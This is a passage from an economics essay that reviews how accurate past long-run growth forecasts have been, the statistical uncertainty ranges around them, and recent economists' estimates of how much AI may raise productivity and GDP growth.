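For a country that had grown 6 percent a year, the rule gives 3.1 percent and the staff projection 4.4 percent. For a country that had not grown, the rule gives 1.3 percent and the staff projection 2.2 percent. The staff expected strong growth to last and weak growth to recover quickly. The gap between the staff projections and the rule was larger over twenty years. Ten-year forecasts by the OECD and private forecasters were also more optimistic than the rule.

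Even a smaller gap would matter for government budgets. In Ho and Mauro's example, a government expects its debt to stay at 50 percent of GDP. If growth is half a percentage point lower than expected for twenty years and policy does not change, the debt rises above 90 percent. The IMF's five-year forecasts were also about half a point more optimistic for countries about to enter an IMF loan programme, when accurate forecasts are most needed.

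Private forecasters have become much more pessimistic about long-run growth. Consensus Economics surveys them and publishes their average forecast for growth six to ten years ahead. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) covers these forecasts for 38 economies, which produce about 90 percent of world output. The average forecast rose from 3.0 percent in 1998 to 3.4 percent in 2007, just before the financial crisis. By 2018, forecasters had cut their forecasts by an average of 1.4 percentage points, even though smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning were spreading quickly.

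Forecasters had reason to be gloomy, because forecasts of world growth made a decade earlier had been too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. These long-range forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts made three years ahead. Kose and colleagues warned in 2019 that even the reduced forecasts might be too high. So far, growth has instead exceeded the 2018 forecast of 2.5 percent for roughly 2024 to 2028. World output at market exchange rates grew a little under 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

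All three studies find that forecasts were too optimistic, but two of them mostly test forecasts against growth during the financial crisis and its aftermath. In other periods forecasters have been too pessimistic, as Americans were after 1945 and as respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters were about productivity in the 1990s. Forecasters' more general fault seems to be that they follow recent growth. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) found that individual professional forecasters disagree about the long run and that their views of it drift over time.

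### How large an error to expect

Even a perfect forecasting method would miss, because growth varies from year to year. Suppose each year's growth varies randomly and independently around a fixed average. The standard deviation, s, is the typical size of that variation. If growth follows a bell curve, about 68 percent of years fall within one standard deviation of the average.

A forecaster who projects the average of the past T years over the next h years makes two errors. The next h years will have some luck of their own, good or bad, and their average will typically differ from the true one by s/√h. The past T years had luck too, so the forecaster's estimate is typically off by s/√T. Since the errors are independent, their squares add:

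typical error = s × √(1/h + 1/T)

With s = 2 percentage points, a 25-year forecast and 75 years of past data, this is:

2 × √(1/25 + 1/75) = 0.46 percentage points

If past growth averaged 2 percent, the 68 percent range for average growth over the next 25 years is about 1.5 to 2.5 percent. The typical error for a ten-year forecast is 0.67 percentage points, so Gordon's 0.9-point error for 2015 to 2025 was large but not extraordinary.

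The typical error in the growth rate shrinks as the horizon lengthens, from 0.46 percentage points at 25 years to 0.31 at 100 years, because good and bad years cancel out. The error in the level of income still grows, from about 12 percent to about 36 percent, because the growth error compounds over more years.

### When the average drifts

The formula is too confident if the underlying average changes. Suppose it moves up or down at random by about 0.2 points a year. Yearly growth is so noisy that even the best estimate of the current average will typically be off by about 0.6 points. The average will also keep moving, which adds another 0.6 points or so over the next 25 years. Ordinary year-to-year variation adds 0.4 points, as before, and the combined error is:

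√(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

That is about twice the error with a fixed average, and the gap widens with time.

| Years ahead | Typical error if the average is fixed (points) | Typical error if the average drifts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

It is hard to tell whether growth drifts this much. If the average American growth rate had moved in random steps of 0.2 points a year, it would typically have moved about 2.4 points between 1870 and 2014. It stayed within about half a point of 2 percent, so either its drift is smaller or something pulls it back. Japan is a better example of drift, because its growth in income per person fell from 9 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent in the 1990s.

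*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) presents a method for forecasters who do not know how much the average drifts. It first removes short-term ups and downs, since one recession is little help in predicting the next 50 years. For American data from 1947 to 2014, it keeps the overall average and 12 numbers that describe swings lasting longer than about 11 years.

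The method then estimates how long the swings persist, using a number called d. If d is 0, growth soon returns to a fixed average, and if d is 1, the average drifts without limit. If d is negative, fast decades tend to follow slow ones, as when an economy makes up lost ground after a depression. The method first treats every value from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely, then combines their forecasts, giving more weight to the values that fit the data better. For American GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, and values above 0.6 fit much worse.

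The table shows the resulting 67 percent ranges, starting in 2014.

| Years ahead | US growth of GDP per person, data since 1947 (percent a year) | Same, data since 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| 25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

Actual growth from 2014 to 2024 was about 1.7 percent a year, inside both ten-year ranges, though growth is likely to fall inside ranges that wide. Müller and Watson also calculate more cautious ranges that allow for persistent drift even if there is little sign of it in the data. With the data since 1947, this lowers the bottom of the 75-year range from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

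The data since 1901 give wider ranges because they include the Great Depression and two world wars. Müller and Watson illustrate this by forecasting as if from 1946. American growth had averaged 1.86 percent a year since 1901 but had swung enormously, so even with a fixed average, the 67 percent range for the next 46 years was 0.1 to 3.7 percent. Income per person would have risen 5 percent by 1992 at the bottom of that range and more than fivefold at the top. Actual growth was 2.1 percent a year, which raised income per person 2.6-fold. The range contained the outcome but was too wide to be much use for planning the postwar decades.

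### Testing the ranges against history

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2021), Kurt Lunsford of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Kenneth West of the University of Wisconsin tested several forecasting methods, including Müller and Watson's. They used data on GDP per person in 17 countries since 1871 and on output per hour in 23 countries since 1891.

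The researchers began with the first 48 years of each series. For GDP per person, they used data for 1871 to 1918 to produce 68 percent ranges for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They recorded whether actual growth fell inside each range, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. If the method is well calibrated, about 68 percent of the outcomes should fall inside the ranges.

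| Median coverage of 68 percent ranges, all methods | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 17 countries | 72% | 74% | 57% |
| Output per hour, 23 countries | 75% | 67% | 69% |

Typical coverage is close to 68 percent, but it varies widely. Lunsford and West counted coverage between 58 and 78 percent as close enough. Only 36 percent of their tests for GDP per person and 26 percent of those for output per hour met that standard. With Müller and Watson's method, coverage for GDP per person over 10 and 25 years ran from 43 percent in one country to 93 percent in another. A government using these ranges could not have known in advance whether the ranges for its country were much too narrow or much too wide.

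The simple formula for a fixed average produced ranges that were slightly too narrow. They covered 61 percent of outcomes in the median test, both for GDP per person and for output per hour. This suggests that growth drifts somewhat, but not much.

When Lunsford and West used only data from 1919 onward, the ranges became too wide. Median coverage rose to 85 percent for GDP per person and 80 percent for output per hour. They don't explain why, but the calmer postwar economy is a likely reason. Methods fitted to data from the Depression and the war would have forecast more turbulence than occurred, as in the 1946 example.

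The plain average of past growth was hard to beat as a single-number forecast. It had the smallest typical error in 40 percent of the tests for GDP per person, more than any other method. A method that assumed the latest trend would continue made typical errors about 2.5 times as large for GDP per person and more than twice as large for output per hour. This is the strongest evidence in these studies against giving recent growth too much weight.

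Lunsford and West (2024) extended the test to 136 series, including inflation, population growth and interest rates. Over 10 and 25 years, Müller and Watson's method was reasonably well calibrated for growth and other variables that tend to return to an average. Its median coverage for this group was 73 percent at 10 years and 67 percent at 25. The fixed-average formula covered only 50 and 42 percent, mainly because inflation, money and population growth drift much more than output does. At 50 years, no method was reliable. The published version, Lunsford and West (2026), reaches the same conclusion about 10 and 25 years.

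Müller and Watson's ranges had better coverage for this group, but they were typically more than 50% wider than the formula's. The two sets of ranges had almost the same Winkler scores, which penalise both width and misses. The wider ranges are still better for someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises.

The experiment's thousands of forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because ranges that start a year apart cover nearly the same period. Each country provides only about nine separate ten-year periods, three 25-year periods and one 50-year period. The countries also went through the same wars and depressions. We therefore know a fair amount about how ten-year forecasts perform, but much less about 50-year forecasts.

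The US Social Security Administration projects growth 75 years ahead, with low-cost and high-cost scenarios but no stated probabilities. In 2021 it projected that GDP per person would grow 1.6 percent a year until 2045, with scenarios at 1.2 and 2.1 percent. Müller and Watson's method gave a similar central forecast of 1.5 percent, but its 68 percent range, from 0.7 to 2.3 percent, was nearly twice as wide as the range between the official scenarios. Treating those scenarios as the limits of likely growth would therefore be overconfident.

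### A century ahead

Climate research requires even longer forecasts, because future emissions depend partly on how rich the world becomes. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked economists what range of growth they expected up to 2100 and also applied Müller and Watson's method to past data. Their main estimate is that world GDP per person will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They concluded that existing forecasts greatly understated the uncertainty.

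One standard deviation either side of 2.1 percent gives a range of 1.0 to 3.2 percent. Over 90 years, growth at the bottom of that range would make the average person about 2.4 times as rich, and growth at the top about 17 times as rich. The standard deviation of 1.1 points is far larger than the 0.3 points that the fixed-average formula gives for a century and close to the 1.3 points in the drifting case, so it makes sense only if world growth could move far from its past average and stay there.

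Nobody can score this forecast for decades. Agreement between experts and a statistical model is only modest reassurance, because the experts know the same history that the model uses, so both could easily be wrong in the same way.

Later work has tried to narrow the ranges by using data from more countries. Müller, Watson and the Harvard economist James Stock built a model that links countries' growth paths, so that one country's experience helps forecast another's growth. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* reports that the model gives narrower ranges than forecasting each country alone, but that its 100-year paths still show "very wide uncertainty".

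Some estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide cover even longer periods, because the gas stays in the air for centuries. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses probabilistic projections of growth, population and emissions over roughly 300 years, instead of the five scenarios US officials had used since 2010. That is about six times the 50-year horizon at which Lunsford and West could not find a reliable method.

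## What economists forecast for growth with AI

Müller and Watson base their ranges on past growth alone, without judging what a new technology might do. Economists who forecast growth with AI have to judge how capable AI will become and how much that will raise output. Published estimates run from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of 30 percent a year.

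### The 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

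Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. They estimated the probability of each and forecast growth under each, as well as overall. The descriptions cover what AI is able to do, not how much it is used, and AI counts as able to do a job only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| Scenario for the end of 2030 | What AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 (percent a year) |
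|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours; robots load dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 2.0 |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days; robots load dishwashers in any American home | 47% | 2.6 |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance programmer, does years of research in months or days and runs companies; robots do chores and plumbing in any home | 14% | 3.3 |

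Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent, which is also the economists' median overall forecast. The other groups gave similar forecasts for the next few years but differed more on the late 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid.

| Median forecast of real GDP growth (percent a year) | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
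|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

These figures are for total GDP, and slow population growth makes them less cautious than they look. The Congressional Budget Office expects the American population to grow only 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). Total growth of 2.5 percent would then mean about 2.2 percent per person, slightly above the long-run average of 2 percent. Karger and colleagues describe the 3.5 percent forecast for the rapid scenario as large but not unprecedented, since total GDP grew about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. But that forecast implies growth of more than 3 percent a year per person, faster than in any of the periods since 1870 in Jones's figures, including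 the postwar boom.

The economists were unsure how fast the economy would grow in the rapid scenario. Their 80 percent credible interval for growth in 2045–49 runs from 1 to 7 percent a year, where each end is the median of their individual answers. The economy would double in about 70 years at 1 percent growth and in about ten years at 7 percent.

In their written answers, the economists most often cited delay as the reason such powerful AI would add only about a point to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists expected generative AI to assist about 10 percent of work hours in 2030, up from 3 percent in 2024. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought rapid progress could hurt growth, because many people might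 stop working or society might become unstable.

In their summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues also looked at the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts. They expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh every drag on growth. Some doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure if that happened.

Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents to correct for this. The reweighting lowered the forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. They also suspect that respondents stuck too closely to past growth, because the survey showed them a chart of it next to each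 question.

### The scenarios compared with AI in late 2026

AI is already past the slow scenario in programming. When the researchers wrote the survey, the longest software tasks AI could finish at least half the time took a skilled person about two hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 40 hours, or five working days, early in 2027.

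That would not be enough for the moderate scenario, which requires AI to do nearly all such jobs as reliably as a professional. METR's measure requires success only half the time, on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But four years remain before the scenarios' deadline.

In the slow scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. This is already wrong in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog.

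The scenarios also require robots that do housework unaided and cars that drive themselves anywhere, and progress in software and mathematics doesn't show that these are close. Respondents who didn't follow the scenarios literally usually assumed that AI capable of cognitive work would arrive before capable robots, and the evidence so far supports that assumption.

If this news rules out the slow scenario, and the economists' remaining probability is split in the same proportions as before, 77 percent moderate and 23 percent rapid, their growth forecast rises from 2.5 to 2.8 percent (0.77 × 2.6 + 0.23 × 3.3). Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3 percent. The economists' growth forecasts depend mostly on their views about the economy and very little on their views about AI. A different group of forecasters, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher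 probability, but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Other economists have estimated AI's effect by multiplying a few numbers. The best-known calculation is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a technology cuts the cost of some tasks, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy.

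*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compilation by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), sets out the inputs:

- AI could do or speed up about 20 percent of American work tasks.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent on average in those tasks.

Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the tasks, so the gain over ten years is:

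0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent

Acemoglu's estimate works out to 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the 27 percent figure comes from experiments on easy tasks, such as writing a short document, where it is clear what a good result looks like. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to about 0.5 percent.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the inputs, which all describe AI at about the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The 20 percent comes from people's ratings of what such a model could help with. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. The 27 percent averages a few early experiments with chatbots. Acemoglu was forecasting the gain from using roughly that technology for ten years, and his calculation leaves out further progress and new products.

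Because the inputs are multiplied, moderate changes in each can have a large combined effect. If AI could help with 50 percent of tasks, firms found half of those worth automating, and the saving was 40 percent, the ten-year gain would be 5.7 percent. That is eight times Acemoglu's figure, although each input is less than three times his.

### Higher estimates from similar methods

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with their own reading of the research on each input. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. As a check, they estimated that AI would add about 1.3 points a year if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched computers in the United States around 2000. These comparisons are useful for scale, but they assume that AI will rank among the most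 successful technologies in history.

The OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. Its estimate for labour productivity growth was higher, at 0.4 to 0.9 points, because firms also buy more equipment when it becomes more useful. Both estimates account for the way industries affect each other. Cheaper legal or software services lower costs for every firm that buys them, which adds to the gain. But if AI makes some services much cheaper while haircuts and nursing stay the same, people spend a larger share of their money on haircuts and nursing, where productivity hardly grows. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, reduces the gain.

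In 2025 the OECD extended its estimates to the whole G7 and raised the top of its range for AI's contribution to American labour productivity growth to 1.3 percentage points. It estimated gains up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries, which have smaller finance and technology industries and may adopt AI more slowly. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, produced a much lower estimate the same year. It assumed that savings per task would grow from 25 to 40 percent over several decades, but kept Acemoglu's assumption that firms would automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks. The group projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

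| Estimate | Extra growth (percentage points a year) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | US TFP |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | US TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 | TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | US and UK labour productivity |

These estimates all cover about ten years and start from what AI could do in the early 2020s. In 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and estimated a total gain of about 1 percent over five years. They stopped at five years because they thought the method could not capture larger changes further ahead.

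The estimates are therefore best read as conditional on AI not improving much. It has already improved a great deal, so the lowest figures are too low as estimates of what AI could do. They could still be accurate for what it does by the early 2030s if firms are slow to use it.

CBO's official projections include an estimate of AI's effect on growth that is near the bottom of the table. CBO expects American output to be 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune, or about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth would also add about 0.1 points to labour productivity growth once firms had bought the extra equipment.

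CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, because CBO expects slow growth in the number of workers to offset the gains from AI. If GDP grew 2.5 percent a year instead, as the surveyed economists expect, it would be 7 percent higher by 2036. Federal debt that year would then be at most 112 percent of GDP, rather than the 120 percent CBO projects, and any extra tax revenue would lower it further.

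CBO gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year up to 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as its AI adjustment of 0.1 percentage points, so nobody will be able to tell from GDP figures in 2036 whether the adjustment was right.

### When AI replaces labour altogether

Forecasting growth far above anything in the modern record takes a different kind of model, in which AI can eventually do all work. In a 2024 model, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ranked tasks by how much computing power AI needs to perform them, and assumed that the limit of what AI can do rises exponentially. If tasks can be arbitrarily complex, people always have something to do that machines cannot, and growth stays fairly normal. If there is a most complex task and AI reaches it in 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. In that case,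 wages first rise and then fall by roughly 85 percent, because workers compete with cheap machines.

A simplified calculation shows why full automation matters so much. In an ordinary economy, firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and these diminishing returns disappear. Growth is then:

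growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − yearly wear and tear

If people invest 25 percent of output and capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, today's output of about 33 cents a year per dollar of capital would give growth of 3.3 percent. If AI and robots produced a dollar of output a year for each dollar they cost, growth would be 20 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that replace workers and quickly produce output worth what they cost.

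Depreciation matters just as much. If AI chips lost a quarter of their value every year, growth in the second case would be zero unless people invested more than 25 percent, which they might well do if machines were that profitable.

AI could speed growth up further by doing research. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world output has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, more output can again buy more researchers, and growth could pass 30 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort must double every 13 years to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but this would matter much less because research effort could double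 far more often.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including that regulators might hold AI back, that research might prove harder than expected, that people might prefer goods and services made by other people, and that earlier technological revolutions did not bring explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but they did not think high confidence in explosive growth was justified. Karger and colleagues report that the two put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour.

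Bottlenecks seem the most serious objection. Suppose a product needs 100 equal tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over 90 of them at almost no cost. Ten hours of human work then produce what used to take 100, so output per hour rises tenfold and then stops rising unless AI also takes over the remaining tasks. The tenfold rise adds about 12 percent a year to growth if it takes 20 years, and less than 5 percent if it takes 50.

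Current investment is also evidence about how much AI will raise growth. GATE, a model that Erdil and others built at the research group Epoch AI in 2025, has the world economy growing 30 percent a year by 2035 with its default settings. It also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion. Five of the largest technology companies together spent about $450 billion on all their equipment and buildings that year. Investors may have been passing up enormous profits, but it is more plausible that GATE leaves out things that limit the return, such as how slowly people can build power plants and reorganise firms. Erdil has said that he does not expect the United States to grow 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

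Some people in the AI industry forecast very fast growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Even the AI experts in the survey were far more cautious, with a median forecast of 5.3 percent for the late 2040s if progress was rapid.

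### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The published models mostly fit that description. The low estimates are based on AI much like that of 2023, and the very high ones on AI that will do everything. Acemoglu could agree that full automation would transform growth without expecting full automation to happen.

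Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how much of the spread, or variance, in economists' forecasts came from each source. They turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts into two probability distributions, one for the rapid scenario and one for the other two combined. They then divided the total variance into four parts. The first row of the table combines the two parts that reflect each economist's own uncertainty.

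| Source of variance in economists' GDP growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84% | 80% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last figure is small because the economists expected only modest gains even from very capable AI. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, two economists who disagree by 25 percentage points about how likely it is will differ by only a quarter of a point in their growth forecasts.

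Combining the slow and moderate scenarios biases this result because it hides disagreement about which of the two is more likely, which is where economists' views on AI differed most. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent. But economists expected growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario, so the hidden disagreement amounts to less than 2 percent of the variance in 2025–29 and doesn't change the conclusion.

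The result for 2045–49 is harder to trust. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030 but don't cover the next 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the calculation treats that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have pictured different levels of ability within the same scenario, and that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views about AI.

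Still, economists disagree widely about how much growth a given level of AI would produce. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Korinek and Suh's model produces 18 percent growth under close to that condition, yet the economists' median forecast was 3.3 percent for the years to 2030 and 3.5 percent two decades later. The gap depends mostly on how long firms take to use AI and whether the remaining human tasks limit the rest of the economy. Cunningham is right about why published models differ, but better information about AI would settle only part of the disagreement about growth.

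### Has AI already raised productivity growth?

American productivity has grown faster since mid-2022, which is why Brynjolfsson is winning the bet with Gordon. In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Syverson finds that AI alone is unlikely to have started the acceleration. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the acceleration had begun, and AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Americans had also begun starting more businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic, and both can raise productivity.

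A rough calculation also suggests that AI alone could not explain the faster productivity growth after mid-2022. Karger and colleagues gave their respondents an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 percent of work hours in 2024. If it saved 27 percent of the time in those hours, the figure Acemoglu used, it freed about 0.9 percent of all working time. Productivity growth was about 0.7 percentage points a year faster after mid-2022, which adds up to 1.75 percent by the end of 2024. AI could therefore account for about half of the extra growth, but only if workers used all the time they saved to produce more.

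Syverson also checked whether productivity sped up most in the industries that use AI most, such as finance and information, as it should have if AI were responsible. He compared the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025. Industries that used more AI tended to speed up more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

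Much of the weakness comes from retail, which uses little AI but improved a lot. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance. Syverson rightly warns against relying on the stronger link, since dropping an inconvenient industry after seeing the results is an easy way to find a pattern that isn't there. Because the later period begins about three years before ChatGPT's release, much of the growth it measures also cannot be due to generative AI.

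The case that AI is causing the productivity acceleration is stronger for 2025 and 2026, when firms were using it more widely and spending on data centres was large enough to show up in national investment figures. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. Weak productivity figures would not rule out gains from AI, because a new technology's gains can go unmeasured for more than a decade, a pattern called the J-curve. But the current rise in productivity growth is only about half to two-thirds as large as the 1 to 1.5 points that past general-purpose technologies added for a decade or two.

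## What the cases share, and what that implies for AI forecasts

The table lists fourteen forecasts from earlier sections that are old enough to score, at least in part. Errors are in percentage points of annual growth unless the table gives another unit. Where the forecast period has not ended, the outcome covers the years so far.

| Forecaster and date | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Main reason for the error |
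|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | 100 | US income grows 1.4 to 2.1% a year | 2.1% | −0.3 | Growth ran slightly above its earlier trend |
| Keynes, 1930 | 100 | 15-hour week | 38.5 hours (US, 2012) | −23.5 hours | People took most of their gains as goods |
| Hansen, 1938 | Decades | Chronic unemployment without large public investment | Low unemployment, with a larger government | Too pessimistic, but conditional | Missed the baby boom and fast technical progress |
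| Samuelson, 1961 | 29 | Soviet output at 88 to 119% of American in 1990 | About 45% | Level ratio 2.0 to 2.6 | Projected temporary catch-up growth |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1970 | Long run | US productivity grows 2.8% a year | About 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 | +1.3 | Projected the postwar boom |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | 43 | Industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015 | Rose by more than a tenth by 2023 | Wrong direction | Allowed too little for new reserves and technology |
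| Professional forecasters, 1992–98 | 10 | US productivity grows 1.5% a year | 2.1 to 2.7% | −0.6 to −1.2 | Slow recent growth and poor data |
| Fogel, about 2000 | 25 | China buys 45 million cars a year | 24 to 27 million | 65 to 87% too high | American car buying was a poor guide |
| CBO, 2001 | 10 | US productivity grows 2.7% a year | About 2.5% | +0.2 | A fast start hid a slow finish |
| Professional forecasters, 2004 | 10 | US productivity grows 2.5% a year | 1.3% | +1.2 | Projected a boom that was ending |
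| Japanese economists, 2006–07 | 10 | Japanese GDP grows 1.7% a year | 0.4% | +1.3 | Financial crisis; weak labour and capital |
| Summers, 2013 | Up to 20 | Natural rate of interest of −2 to −3% | About zero or higher | −2 or more | Took a slow recovery for a lasting condition |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2014 | 10 | Chinese income grows 5.0% a year | 5.7% | −0.7 | China's boom faded more slowly than most |
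| Gordon, 2016 | 25 | US income grows 0.8% a year | 1.7% | −0.9 | Hours per person did not fall |

### The recurring errors

The most common mistake in the table is to assume that recent growth will continue. The Council of Economic Advisers did this near the end of the postwar boom, Samuelson did it with Soviet growth, and the professional forecasters did it in a slow period and then again in a fast one. In Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts*, Brad DeLong finds that simple projections of American GDP made at any time since the 1890s would have varied much less than economists' forecasts did in the two decades before he wrote, even though the period since the 1890s includes the Great Depression and a world war.

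Today's forecasters may be making the same mistake of extrapolating from recent growth. In every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, the median respondent expects GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically lower, at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The survey followed three years of unusually fast productivity growth.

Japan is an exception to this pattern. Its economists would have done better if they had projected the previous ten years, because the economy really had slowed down. Keynes is another exception, since he ignored the slump around him and in effect extended a sixty-year trend.

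Missed turning points are nearly as common. Official and professional forecasters recognized the American slowdown of 1973, the revival of 1995 and the slowdown after 2004 only years after each began. Greenspan did see the revival early, and Pritchett and Summers were right that China would slow down. But their rule that every boom fades would have wrongly predicted the same for South Korea. Economists who look for turning points also find false ones. Hansen, Gordon and *The Limits to Growth* all announced a break in growth that has not happened as they described.

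Several forecasters, most obviously Keynes, got a number roughly right and its consequences wrong. CBO's 2001 productivity forecast was close, but the budget was in deficit in 2007, when CBO had projected a surplus. Fogel underestimated China's growth and still overestimated its car sales. Summers, by contrast, gave too low a figure for the natural rate of interest, but readers who inferred from it that interest rates would stay low for years were right until 2022.

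This pattern is a reason to treat forecasts of growth with AI separately from forecasts of how AI will affect work. The typical respondent in the 2026 survey expects the share of people who have or want jobs to fall only slightly by 2030, by about as much as ageing alone would cause. That forecast could be badly wrong even if the growth forecast is right.

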